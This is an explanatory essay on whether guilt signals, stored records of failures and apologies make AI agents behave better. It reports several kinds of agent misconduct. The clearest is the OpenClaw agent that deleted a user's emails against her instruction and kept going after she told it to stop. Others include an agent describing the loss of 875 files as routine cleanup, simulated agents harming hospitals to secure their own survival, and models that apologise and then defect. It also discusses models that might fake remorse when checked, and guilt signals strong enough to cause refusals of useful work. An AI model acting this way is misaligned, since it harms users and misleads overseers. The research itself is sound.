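*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) adds a payoff penalty for checking whether the other player feels guilty. Agents that feel guilt without checking avoid the penalty, so in a population where everyone can meet everyone, they start to replace the agents that check. Remorseless defectors then exploit them, and the agents that check come back. This cycle can repeat, and guilt without checking never becomes established.

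Unchecked guilt did better when agents dealt only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had far more connections than the rest. Guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors, and in the networks with a few highly connected agents, unchecked guilt became fairly common when cooperation was rewarding enough. The journal version is *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025). Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* compares the agents to much simpler versions of the characters in the computer game *The Sims*.

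A shop's AI agent deals with anyone who writes to it, so its situation is closer to that of the population without clusters. If it sent money to everyone who complained, some people would complain just to get the money. But it can't use the rule that protected guilt in the models, because a customer whose parcel is late is owed her refund whether or not she has ever apologised for anything. The shop can protect itself by checking that the parcel was late, which the simple agents in the models could not do.

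### Apologies that are hard to fake

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, studied what happens when agents sometimes defect by accident. In their game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player using the grim trigger, a common strategy, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. This works well against cheats, but a single accident can permanently ruin a good partnership.

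In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a guilt-prone agent plays the grim trigger with two changes. It gives up some of its payoff to apologise when it defects by accident, and it forgives others who apologise. Fakers can exploit this by apologising every time and always defecting again. The model allows two defences. Partners might be able to spot some of the fakes, or apologising might reduce the payoff enough that faking isn't worthwhile.

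Apologising is a greater burden for fakers than for guilt-prone agents, even if each apology requires the same sacrifice from everyone. When accidents happen in 1% of rounds, a guilt-prone agent seldom has to apologise, and each apology can save a long run of cooperation. A faker has to apologise after every round, and its easy gains end once the other player realises an apology is fake.

Guilt was most likely to take hold at a cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at a cost of 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When they worked less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to spread, because it burdened sincere agents for little benefit. Guilt also did better when the same players met for longer. Even then, a population of only defectors stayed that way, so guilt could spread only from a favourable starting mix.

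An AI agent does poorly on both counts, because it can write a moving apology with almost no effort and may never deal with the same customer again. Rosenstock and O'Connor also point out that the strategy in their model is only a pattern of behaviour, which an organism can follow without feeling guilt. Guilt evolved in people because it led them to apologise and stop defecting. An engineer can try to program an agent to do those things directly.

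### A robot that loses its weapons

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed an early system of this kind, an "ethical adaptor" for military robots that could use lethal force with some independence from their operators. As Pereira and colleagues describe it, the robot kept a number representing guilt, which rose when either the operator or the robot identified a lethal action that should not have happened. Once the number reached a set threshold, the software stopped the robot from taking further lethal action.

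This guilt works by taking an option away from the robot, so the robot doesn't have to understand what it did or choose to behave better. A company could do the same with a coding agent by withdrawing its permission to delete folders after one serious accident. That might have protected Craig's next project, but it would not bring back the files from this one.

The lock also depends on someone noticing the harm. A strike that nobody identifies as a mistake doesn't add to the number, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder and reports success would likewise keep its permissions.

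### A guilt variable for language models

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tried to produce guilt-like behaviour in language models without taking any options away. They built a game called DECIDE-SIM in which four agents, all copies of one model, try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn. Agents can draw from a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid for 10 units at a time. Their instructions say that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it directly harms people.

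In the hardest setting, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds 10 units, so all four survive if each takes exactly 2.5. In the other two settings, the agents start with more than they need, so they don't have to take anything.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models and recorded 570 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never tapped the grid, and fewer than half of them survived the hardest setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents tapped it 36 times per run in that setting, though they had only 52 turns between them. They still tapped it about 25 times when they began with more than twice the power they needed. Hardly any agent of any model gave power to another agent.

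The researchers then added the guilt system to two of the models that had behaved worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. A variable called "cortisol", after the stress hormone, jumps to 10 when an agent taps the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While it is above a threshold, the software adds a line to the text the agent reads, saying that the agent feels strong guilt and has "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable, "endorphin", rises when agents share power or gather at a discussion table, and the software then adds a line about satisfaction and connection to the group.

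In the hardest setting, the share of turns in which Gemini's agents tapped the grid fell from 69% to 15%, a drop of more than three-quarters. Mohammadi and Yavari call this a 54% reduction, but 54 is the difference in percentage points.

Their other headline result, a rise of over 1000% in cooperative behaviour, is much weaker than it sounds. Gemini's agents started from a score of 0.2, so almost any increase would look large as a percentage. The score also adds the number of messages and invitations in a run to the rate at which agents gave each other power. Messages and invitations account for 10.9 of the new score of 10.94. Gifts of power rose from none to 2.3 per run for Gemini, and from none to 0.6 for Qwen.

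Still, the agents began to apologise and offer one another power, which they had almost never done before. In one run, an agent called Gamma reasoned that it could compensate for the harm by giving power to the others, and tried to give some to Alpha. The attempt failed because agents can transfer power only at the discussion table, and Gamma was still at the grid.

Gamma's offer of compensation would not have repaired much even if it had worked. In its reasoning, Gamma blamed itself for tapping a grid that supplies hospitals, but it offered the compensation to another agent. No agent could have done better, because the game has no action for returning power to the grid. The guilt messages led the agents to try to make amends to whoever they could reach.

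### Guilt or a prompt?

Calling these apologies spontaneous is generous, since the software had just told the agents that they felt guilty and wanted to put things right. To find out whether the variable added anything, Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting similar sentences into the agents' instructions from the start. These told each agent that it would feel guilty if it tapped the grid and satisfied if it shared power. Other runs used only one of the two kinds of message, or added a memory of past taps. The average number of taps per run in the hardest and easiest settings was:

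| | Gemini, scarce power | Gemini, plentiful power | Qwen, scarce power | Qwen, plentiful power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Fixed instruction | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Guilt and satisfaction messages | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Guilt messages only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction messages only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Both messages and a memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

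When power was plentiful, the fixed instruction did better than the messages for both Gemini and Qwen. When power was scarce, the two did about equally well for Gemini, but the messages had a clear advantage for Qwen. The fixed instruction also led to more gifts of power than the messages for both models in every setting. With plentiful power, Qwen's agents made 19.4 gifts per run under the instruction and one under the messages.

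Another reason Mohammadi and Yavari prefer the messages is that they think guilt is harder to plan for when it arrives only after the act. Agents that knew about the guilt in advance sometimes planned around it. One Gemini agent decided to tap the grid first, then go to the discussion table and give some power away to relieve its guilt. The researchers call this "transactional morality".

But planning to make amends is sometimes acceptable. MacCormick's father, who put off the beach trip, also plans to make amends, but he has a good reason and makes it up to the children he let down. The Gemini agent plans to harm hospital patients and make amends to another program instead of to them.

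The cortisol variable counts as a guilt-like signal, but it affects the model only through a sentence in its prompt. Timing seems to matter in at least one case, Qwen under scarcity. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would respond the same way if told plainly that its last tap took 10 units from hospitals and homes, nor did they give the guilt message to agents that had never touched the grid. The effect may therefore come from being reminded of the harm rather than from the word "guilt". For Qwen with plentiful power, the satisfaction messages alone reduced taps almost as much as the guilt messages alone.

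After each tap, the software stored an entry giving the turn, the cortisol level and the feeling of guilt. Adding these entries reduced the taps further for both models in all three settings. That is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to remember harms, but again, a bare note of what happened might have worked just as well. The entries lasted only for the 13 turns of a game, so the experiment didn't test what effect a note would have in a later session.

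All 11 models are old now, and newer ones may not respond in the same way, because behaviour varied so much between the models tested. In the same setting, without the guilt system, pairs of models behaved significantly differently in about 84% of comparisons. If a model already refuses to tap the grid, the guilt messages have nothing to correct, and a model that recognises the game as a test might behave well for that reason alone.

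### What a level of guilt leaves out

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that designers might include guilt in future artificial agents to keep their behaviour in line with what people expect. In principle, developers could build the signal into the model itself, so that harmful choices became less likely after each accident without any message in its text. They would then have to decide how strong to make it, because an agent with a weak signal might resemble the repeat offenders, which take a penalty for guilt and carry on. If the signal were too strong, the agent might refuse useful work, such as deleting folders that its user wants gone.

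Training creates a further risk, because a model rewarded for showing remorse might learn to show it whenever someone was checking and otherwise behave as before. That would make it a faker in Rosenstock and O'Connor's sense.

Even a well-tuned signal would not identify whom an agent had harmed. The nurse who feels guilty about a delayed operation remembers the patient and can find his family, but a cortisol level of 10 doesn't record which patient was harmed.

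The numbers also fall when nothing has been repaired. In the model that Pereira and colleagues built, the counter falls when the agent gives up some of its payoff, even though nobody receives it. In DECIDE-SIM, cortisol falls by 1 each turn whatever the agent does, and giving power away doesn't speed this up. An agent could wait for its guilt to pass while the hospital was still short of power. To track the harm, the signal would have to stay high until someone had restored the power or had good reason to stop trying. The software would then need to store what the agent took, from whom, and how much they had got back.

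## Does a record of its failures make an agent act better or worse?

Reading a record of what it took, and from whom, may also change how an agent works. Ideally, an agent that reads about deleting the wrong folder will check more carefully next time, but it may instead repeat the mistake. This is a risk because language models first learn to write by predicting how a text continues, and a text that shows an agent making one mistake after another is likely to continue with another mistake.

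Researchers have found that a record of its failures can make an agent act better or worse. Nearly all of their studies measure task errors, such as a wrong sum or a failed search on a shopping website, rather than harm to anyone. The results depend on what the software stores, which can be an episode (the raw record of what the agent saw and did during one task) or a lesson (a short piece of advice that a model draws from the episode).

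### Learning from stored failures

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a way to learn from failure without further training. After a failed attempt, a model reads a record of it, works out what went wrong and writes advice. The software keeps the latest one to three pieces of advice and adds them to the agent's prompt for the next attempt. *Reflexion* tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, a rate 22 percentage points higher than that of the same agent without the advice.

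In another test, which used questions about Wikipedia articles, agents that reread their last attempt and wrote a lesson from it scored 8 points higher than agents that only reread it.

The software reset the game before each new attempt at a household task, which Craig can't do with his project. The spatula was back in its drawer, and the earlier failure had no lasting consequences.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies lessons from one task to different ones. A model judges whether each task succeeded and writes a few lessons from it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. When a new task arrives, the software adds the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks to the agent's instructions. This raised the success rate of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as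 shops and forums. The success rate rose by 7.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Most of the benefit of memory came from successes. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The lessons from failures added about six completed tasks. Adding failures helped less or hurt with other kinds of memory. In a system that stored whole episodes, adding failed ones raised the success rate from 40.6% to 41.7%. In a system that stored step-by-step routines, it lowered the rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a failed routine still looks like a set of steps to follow.

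Two other papers suggest that failures are worth storing. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that stores more concrete tips than ReasoningBank does, including some from runs in which the agent made a mistake and recovered. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Part of that gap may exist because some types of error are always easier to recover from.

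These systems depend on a judgment of which attempts failed. In Ouyang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time, though the agent did about equally well with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) retested ReasoningBank and found lessons from failed runs that had been stored as if they came from successful ones. The agents mentioned stored lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average, and sometimes followed a lesson when the current web page called for something else.

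Mislabelling a harm could do more damage than mislabelling a search. In spikelab's project, a model described the loss of 875 files as routine cleanup. A system like ReasoningBank might have stored that as a good way to tidy a repository.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite effect, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, it gets one word from the list and must add its number to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly but became less accurate as the task went on.

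The decline could have happened just because the text was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically make a new answer wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. The models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

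Making the models larger didn't solve this problem, but having them reason before answering did, at least for the Qwen3 models tested. With reasoning on, these models were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. An agent that ignored a note about Craig's files in the same way wouldn't imitate the deletion, but it wouldn't restore the files either.

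Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three sets of more realistic agent tasks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures involved something similar, such as an agent that kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on their own reading of each run, so they are much less certain than the results for the running total.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tried to identify which part of a record causes the repetition. When an agent's command fails, the software normally adds both the command and the error message to the text the agent reads. Gumaan measured how likely six small models were to choose each of four possible commands before and after this addition. The probability of choosing the failed command rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

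Most of the increase came from having the exact command in the text. About 83% of the increase remained when the software acknowledged the command without indicating whether it had worked. Telling the model not to repeat the command made no difference. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase.

Deleting all trace of the failed attempt produced more exact repetitions than any other method, because it put the model back in the same position as when it chose the command. The largest model in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the far larger models behind today's coding agents might not copy their failed commands like this. But deletion is a problem for models of any size, because an agent with no information about the junctions in Craig's project has the same reasons to run the script as it had the first time.

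### Copying a stored case

An error can also recur in a later task if the software stores it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents: one answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the software gave the agent the most similar earlier tasks as examples, along with what the agent had done in them. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. The software could then store the new wrong answer too, and the agent could copy it in a later task.

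The share of tasks that each agent got right depended on what the software stored:

| What the software stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

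Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. Deleting examples that tended to lead to poor results also improved all three agents when the software judged results against known answers, and raised accuracy on network attacks to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the same policy lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it deleted good examples. Deleting examples that the agent seldom retrieved cut the memory's size by more than half, usually with little effect on accuracy.

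These policies make sense for a collection of examples, but they would be a poor way to keep track of debts. Suppose the travel company used them for its only memory store. Leila's cancelled room is a bad example of how to handle a booking, so the software would probably never save it. If it did, it might delete the entry in April because nobody had looked it up since March, and Leila didn't write to ask for her £300 until May.

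The agents in this study had little reason not to copy past mistakes, because the software gave them past cases as examples to follow and didn't mark the wrong ones. The results are therefore good evidence against keeping unlabelled mistakes among an agent's examples, but weaker evidence against keeping a note that describes a mistake as a mistake.

Warnings can greatly improve an agent's performance. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based game of science tasks, whose memory supplied a detailed procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite aim. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100, although an agent with no memory solved the task. Linking stored procedures to contrasting cases, so that the agent received a warning along with the procedure, raised the overall score in the game from 78.7 to as much as 96.7, though the warning still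 depended on the model heeding it.

### Lessons that wear out

Lessons can also get worse over time, because many systems have a model rewrite them whenever new experience comes in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles.

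Rewriting the lessons had removed the conditions under which they applied, or merged lessons from puzzles that had little in common. In another test, accuracy was 43.2% when the model edited its lessons in place and 70.0% when it could only add new lessons without seeing the old ones. Keeping the original episodes worked best, at 76.6%. Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%.

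This seems to conflict with the studies in which lessons did better than episodes. But Zhang and colleagues used episodes that contained correct solutions, which are safe to copy, while Gumaan's models were copying commands that had just failed. The same tendency to imitate would explain why a raw episode helps an agent when it records a success and can hurt when it records a failure.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an agent read lessons and could also open the episodes behind them. It scored higher than an agent with only the lessons, by 10.8 points in cases where it had opened an episode because something was blocking its progress and by 3.7 points where nothing had gone wrong. These agents got guidance from failed runs that they didn't get from successful ones.

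### Reading about past misconduct

A model that avoids repeating an unsuccessful search might still repeat a harmful action. In the DECIDE-SIM game, agents tapped the forbidden grid less often when they could read entries about their earlier taps, but those entries also included statements that the agents had felt guilty. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) reports that, under neutral instructions, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful next step after reading about three harmful ones, while some other models did so in up to 76% of scenarios. The study did not test the models with a harmless history under the same instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of the 76% was due to the harmful history.

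*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that models often return to their usual behaviour after someone has altered their earlier replies, without mentioning the alteration. An agent that responded this way after causing real harm would be safer to keep using, but the person it had harmed might never hear about it. Neither study tested how a model behaves in a later session after being told about harm it had actually caused.

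### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an agent disobeyed an instruction, admitted it and saved a lesson for itself. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small practice inbox. It worked well there for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so she tried it on her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as Simon Willison quotes her. The agent began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without asking. Yue messaged it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

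Yue said that her real inbox was too big for the agent's context window, so the software shortened the text to make room and lost her instruction. That is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and she could not rule out another factor. When another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but may have missed something (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). Accounts of the damage also differ. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

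Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports from Yue's screenshots that the agent afterwards acknowledged violating her instructions and apologised. It also said it had saved a new rule to memory. If the first instruction was lost when the software shortened the conversation, memory was a sensible place for the new one. But the agent had also carried on after Yue told it to stop, so a program that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have protected her better.

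The new rule didn't restore the emails the agent had already deleted. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered many of them, but she would have needed a list of those emails to tell them apart from the ones she had deleted herself.

### Lessons, episodes and debts

The evidence moderately favours lessons over raw episodes for preventing the same failure. Both results support this, though the gain from adding failures to ReasoningBank was small and Gumaan's models were tiny. A good lesson describes what went wrong and when the advice applies. Once a model has written a lesson, the software should leave it unchanged and keep the original episode where the agent can open it if the lesson isn't enough.

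A lesson of this kind records almost nothing about what an agent's victim is owed, partly by design. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reprints ReasoningBank's instructions for writing lessons, which tell the model to leave out specific websites, queries and pieces of text. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) uses a similar prompt for failed household tasks that also rules out product names. Leaving these details out makes a lesson useful for other tasks. A model might write "Confirm the booking number before cancelling" after the hotel room was cancelled, which could help every later customer but doesn't mention Leila or her £300.

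The episode contains her name and the booking, but it ends when the session ends, so it can't show that she paid £300 more for another room that night, or whether the company has since paid her back. Someone would have to record that separately and update the record if the company repaid her.

A separate entry for the debt needn't make the agent more likely to cancel the wrong room again. Gumaan's models copied the exact wording of a failed command, and the company can repay Leila without that wording. The entry "The booking agent cancelled Leila's room by mistake on 9 March, and the company owes her £300" contains no command for an agent to copy, though researchers haven't yet tested entries like it.

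## What does an apology from an AI agent accomplish?

An apology from the travel company's booking agent, however long, would not by itself get Leila her £300, and the company could send the money without one. Whether the apology would help her depends on what apologies are for.

### What a full apology includes

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists the twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith gives to a categorical apology, his term for the most serious kind. Someone who apologises in this way gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, and is the person responsible. They name the harm they did instead of confessing to a smaller one, and they name the moral principle they broke, which their victim also accepts. They address the victim directly, as a moral agent, and their regret is unconditional. They mean what they say, and they feel sorrow or guilt. They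 commit to making up for the harm. They also commit to never doing it again, which Smith takes to mean resisting the temptation for the rest of their lives.

Smith offers the twelve features as a benchmark, and few apologies have them all. A bank's recorded apology for keeping a caller on hold is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology and think playing music instead would make little difference.

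*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) draws up a similar list from research on human apologies. Its example is Taylor, a café server who looks at a phone while carrying a coffee and spills it over Ashley's book. Taylor says sorry, admits to being careless, explains about the phone, promises to keep it away and offers to replace the book. The last item on the list is following through, so Taylor also has to put the phone away and replace the book. Taylor can say everything else immediately, but a new book may take a week to arrive, and an AI agent's session could end long before then.

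### The case against chatbot apologies

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is at most rote, however well it fits the occasion. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer a few days earlier had lost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this was, and wanted to help make things right, but it had to ask what the question had been about.

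Part of Magnus and colleagues' argument is that people apologise by speaking, much as an umpire makes a call by announcing it. Apologising requires a certain social standing and an attitude towards one's own act. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions of any kind. Even if a chatbot could believe that some files were missing, they think it would still lack the first-person belief "I deleted them". It writes "I" because people do so in the text it learned from.

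Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could treat the apology as a useful fiction. Someone can point out a star by saying it is just above Orion's belt, without believing in Orion, because the fiction directs the listener to a real part of the sky. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions might be useful in the same way, since users can still learn something about the world from its output. But pretending that it apologises only adds imaginary facts about the chatbot. They allow for an exception if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could then learn from its apologies how serious a mistake was.

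The rest of the argument concerns moral agency. A victim who accepts an apology treats the other party as accountable and able to commit to behaving better. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't make that commitment, partly because many of them lose the conversation when the user closes it. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unjustified. And if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement doesn't come from a decision expressed in the apology.

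Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about beliefs is contested. Whether the claim about memory holds depends on the software, and they note that some chatbots already carry information from one conversation to another. If a coding agent apologises for deleting a folder and adds a rule to its instruction file in the same session, it has begun to do what it promised, regardless of what it believes.

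An AI agent could apologise to Leila on the company's behalf if the company had authorised it to, even if the company is the one that owes her the money. People often apologise for their employers. A clerk at the travel company's desk can say "We're sorry we cancelled your room" without having cancelled it, and the apology counts because the company stands behind it. If nobody at the company knew about either the cancellation or the agent's apology, the message would not count as an apology from the company.

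### An apology that changes priorities

Engineers can also build an apology that changes a machine's behaviour, without settling what the machine means by it. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI apology* with a simulated household robot, using a loop they call Act-Assess-Apologise. The robot's main job was to collect some rubbish and return home. It could also try not to leave a table out of place or run over the cat's tail, but because of the room's layout, it couldn't do the job properly and avoid both.

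The loop works like this:

1. **Act:** the robot takes a step according to its current priorities.
2. **Assess:** it checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for something it has just done that could be the reason, such as moving the table.
3. **Apologise:** it fills in a template that acknowledges the harm, explains what caused it and promises to avoid it. It then gives that harm a higher priority.

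The robot's priorities depend on thresholds. Each of its three aims has a minimum score that the robot tries to reach before it pursues anything further. If the threshold for the cat is the lowest possible score, the robot always meets it, so the cat has no influence on what the robot does. Raising the threshold makes the robot take the cat into account. The robot had already practised for 4,000 rounds with different combinations of thresholds, so after an apology it only had to switch to behaviour it had already learned.

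Harland and colleagues tested the robot in two room layouts with simulated users who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. In one layout, the robot normally ran over the cat's tail. When the user cared only about the cat, the robot went from always running over the tail to never doing so in six of the eight starting settings, after an average of one apology per trial. It moved the table instead, which didn't bother this user.

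A user who minded about both the table and the cat fared worse. In all 800 rounds, the robot protected the table, ran over the cat's tail and apologised. The apology is at least honest, because under the template a robot that has already given a harm priority tells the user that it can't improve. In the other layout, the robot often kept its promise about the table by failing to collect the rubbish, and sometimes it repeated a pointless movement until time ran out. Harland and colleagues consider giving up the job desirable when the harm is serious enough.

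The test made it easy to work out who was to blame, because the robot could read the simulated user's mood perfectly and only the robot ever upset the user. No human heard the apologies, and they repaired nothing, since the table stayed where the robot had left it.

Still, the robot was able to keep its promise to the user who minded about the cat because the new threshold stayed in place between rounds. If the software had restored the old thresholds every morning, the robot would have run over the cat's tail and apologised every day. A coding agent that starts each session without its earlier conversation is in the same position unless someone has saved the change.

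Magnus and colleagues might not object to such a robot. They accept that a better chatbot could credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, but they would still deny that it had taken responsibility. The signal is probably more important to the cat's owner.

### How people respond

People respond to apologies from machines. Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which people judged a robot that apologised to be more competent and likeable. Those who wanted a relationship with the robot responded particularly well to an apology, while those who only wanted it to do a job responded better to compensation. Other results are more mixed. The 2024 review by Harland and colleagues mentions a study in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but only some of its apparent intelligence.

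Apologies also have limits when failures continue. In a 2023 experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

Admitting a moral wrong can backfire. Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that people accused of incompetence regained more trust by apologising than by denying it, but that people accused of dishonesty did better with a denial. Someone who lacks skill may improve, but an admission of dishonesty reveals the person's character. When evidence of guilt emerged later, those who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied the accusation. An agent's transcript usually contains such evidence. An apology that lowers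 trust also gives the user accurate information, because users should trust an agent less if it has knowingly ignored a rule.

People seem to rate an offer of reparation more highly than an apology. In *Walk the Talk* (2025), Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues had 300 people in three studies read 16 short stories about prejudice by powerful people. In one story, a famous musician underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff, then apologised, offered the technician back pay and a fair salary, did both, or did neither and carried on planning her tour. In the first study, an apology raised ratings of the response by 0.87 points on average, and an offer of reparation raised them by 1.30.

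The effects of apology and reparation overlapped a good deal. An apology added about 1.3 points when the wrongdoer offered nothing else, but only about 0.45 when they also offered reparation. Reparation, unlike an apology, made readers see the original harm as slightly less severe and less intentional. These readers were judging human wrongdoers who hadn't harmed them, so the results may not apply to someone whose own files an agent has deleted. Szanton and colleagues also cite an economic game in which an apologetic message sent with an unfair offer provoked retaliation. A customer who gets a moving apology from an AI booking agent but no refund might react similarly.

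Companies nevertheless have a reason to make their agents apologise warmly. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included explanations and expressed empathy. If such an apology restores a user's trust while the agent remains just as likely to delete the wrong folder, it may leave the user worse off.

### Do agents act on their apologies?

A user could rely on an agent's apologies if the agent apologised only when it had done something wrong and then behaved better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do this. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with both players trying to avoid penalty points. If one defected while the other cooperated, the defector got no penalty and the cooperator got 10. In the standard version,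 both got 2 if they both cooperated and 6 if they both defected.

The researchers set the outcome of the round just finished and told the agents what it was. Each agent then chose whether to apologise, in no more than 30 words, and gave a reason from a fixed list. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. Of the 8,640 records, 7,680 came from runs in which the agents also read about one earlier round and who had apologised after it, 480 came from runs with no earlier round, and 480 came from runs in which agents could offer compensation.

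The agents were therefore apologising for moves they had never made. This makes the experiment a poor model of an agent that has just noticed its own mistake, but a fairly good model of a new session that reads about what an earlier session did.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised when they had defected and seldom when only the other player had. In the runs with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 was 95 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting a cooperative partner than after a partner had exploited it. The gap was 97 points for Gemini but only 14 for Claude. Mistral was instead 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited. Claude sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated, but only in a version of the game where cooperating brought a penalty of 5.

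The complaint that chatbots apologise indiscriminately is therefore fair to only some models. An apology from GPT-5.5 was good evidence that it had defected, but the other player could learn almost nothing from one by Mistral.

Whether Claude apologised also depended on what it read about the earlier round. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both players had apologised in that round, but 23% of the time if it alone had. For Gemini, who had apologised in the earlier round did not clearly predict whether it would apologise.

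The next move matters more to the other player. When Claude apologised for exploiting its partner, it cooperated in the next round about 73% of the time, compared with 41% when it didn't apologise. After both had defected, the figures were 79% and 51%. But when its partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated less often after apologising (48%) than after saying nothing (68%).

Mistral often apologised and then defected. It cooperated only about 20% of the time after apologising for a round in which it was the victim. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% of the time if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising for exploiting a partner. Their partners could have safely trusted these apologies, but cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini.

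The agents' stated reasons were no better at predicting whether cooperation would follow. When Claude exploited its partner and gave "repair trust" as its reason, both players cooperated next about 74% of the time. When Mistral exploited its partner and gave the same reason, both cooperated next about 23% of the time.

Some of these broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The instructions called the two moves Option A and Option B, and agents sometimes recommended Option A as the cooperative choice when it was defection. One Claude agent suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA". An agent that apologises, proposes Option A and then plays it has misread the table of penalties but kept its word. In another exchange, though, Claude proposed Option B, the cooperative move, and then defected against a partner that cooperated.

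### When an apology comes with compensation

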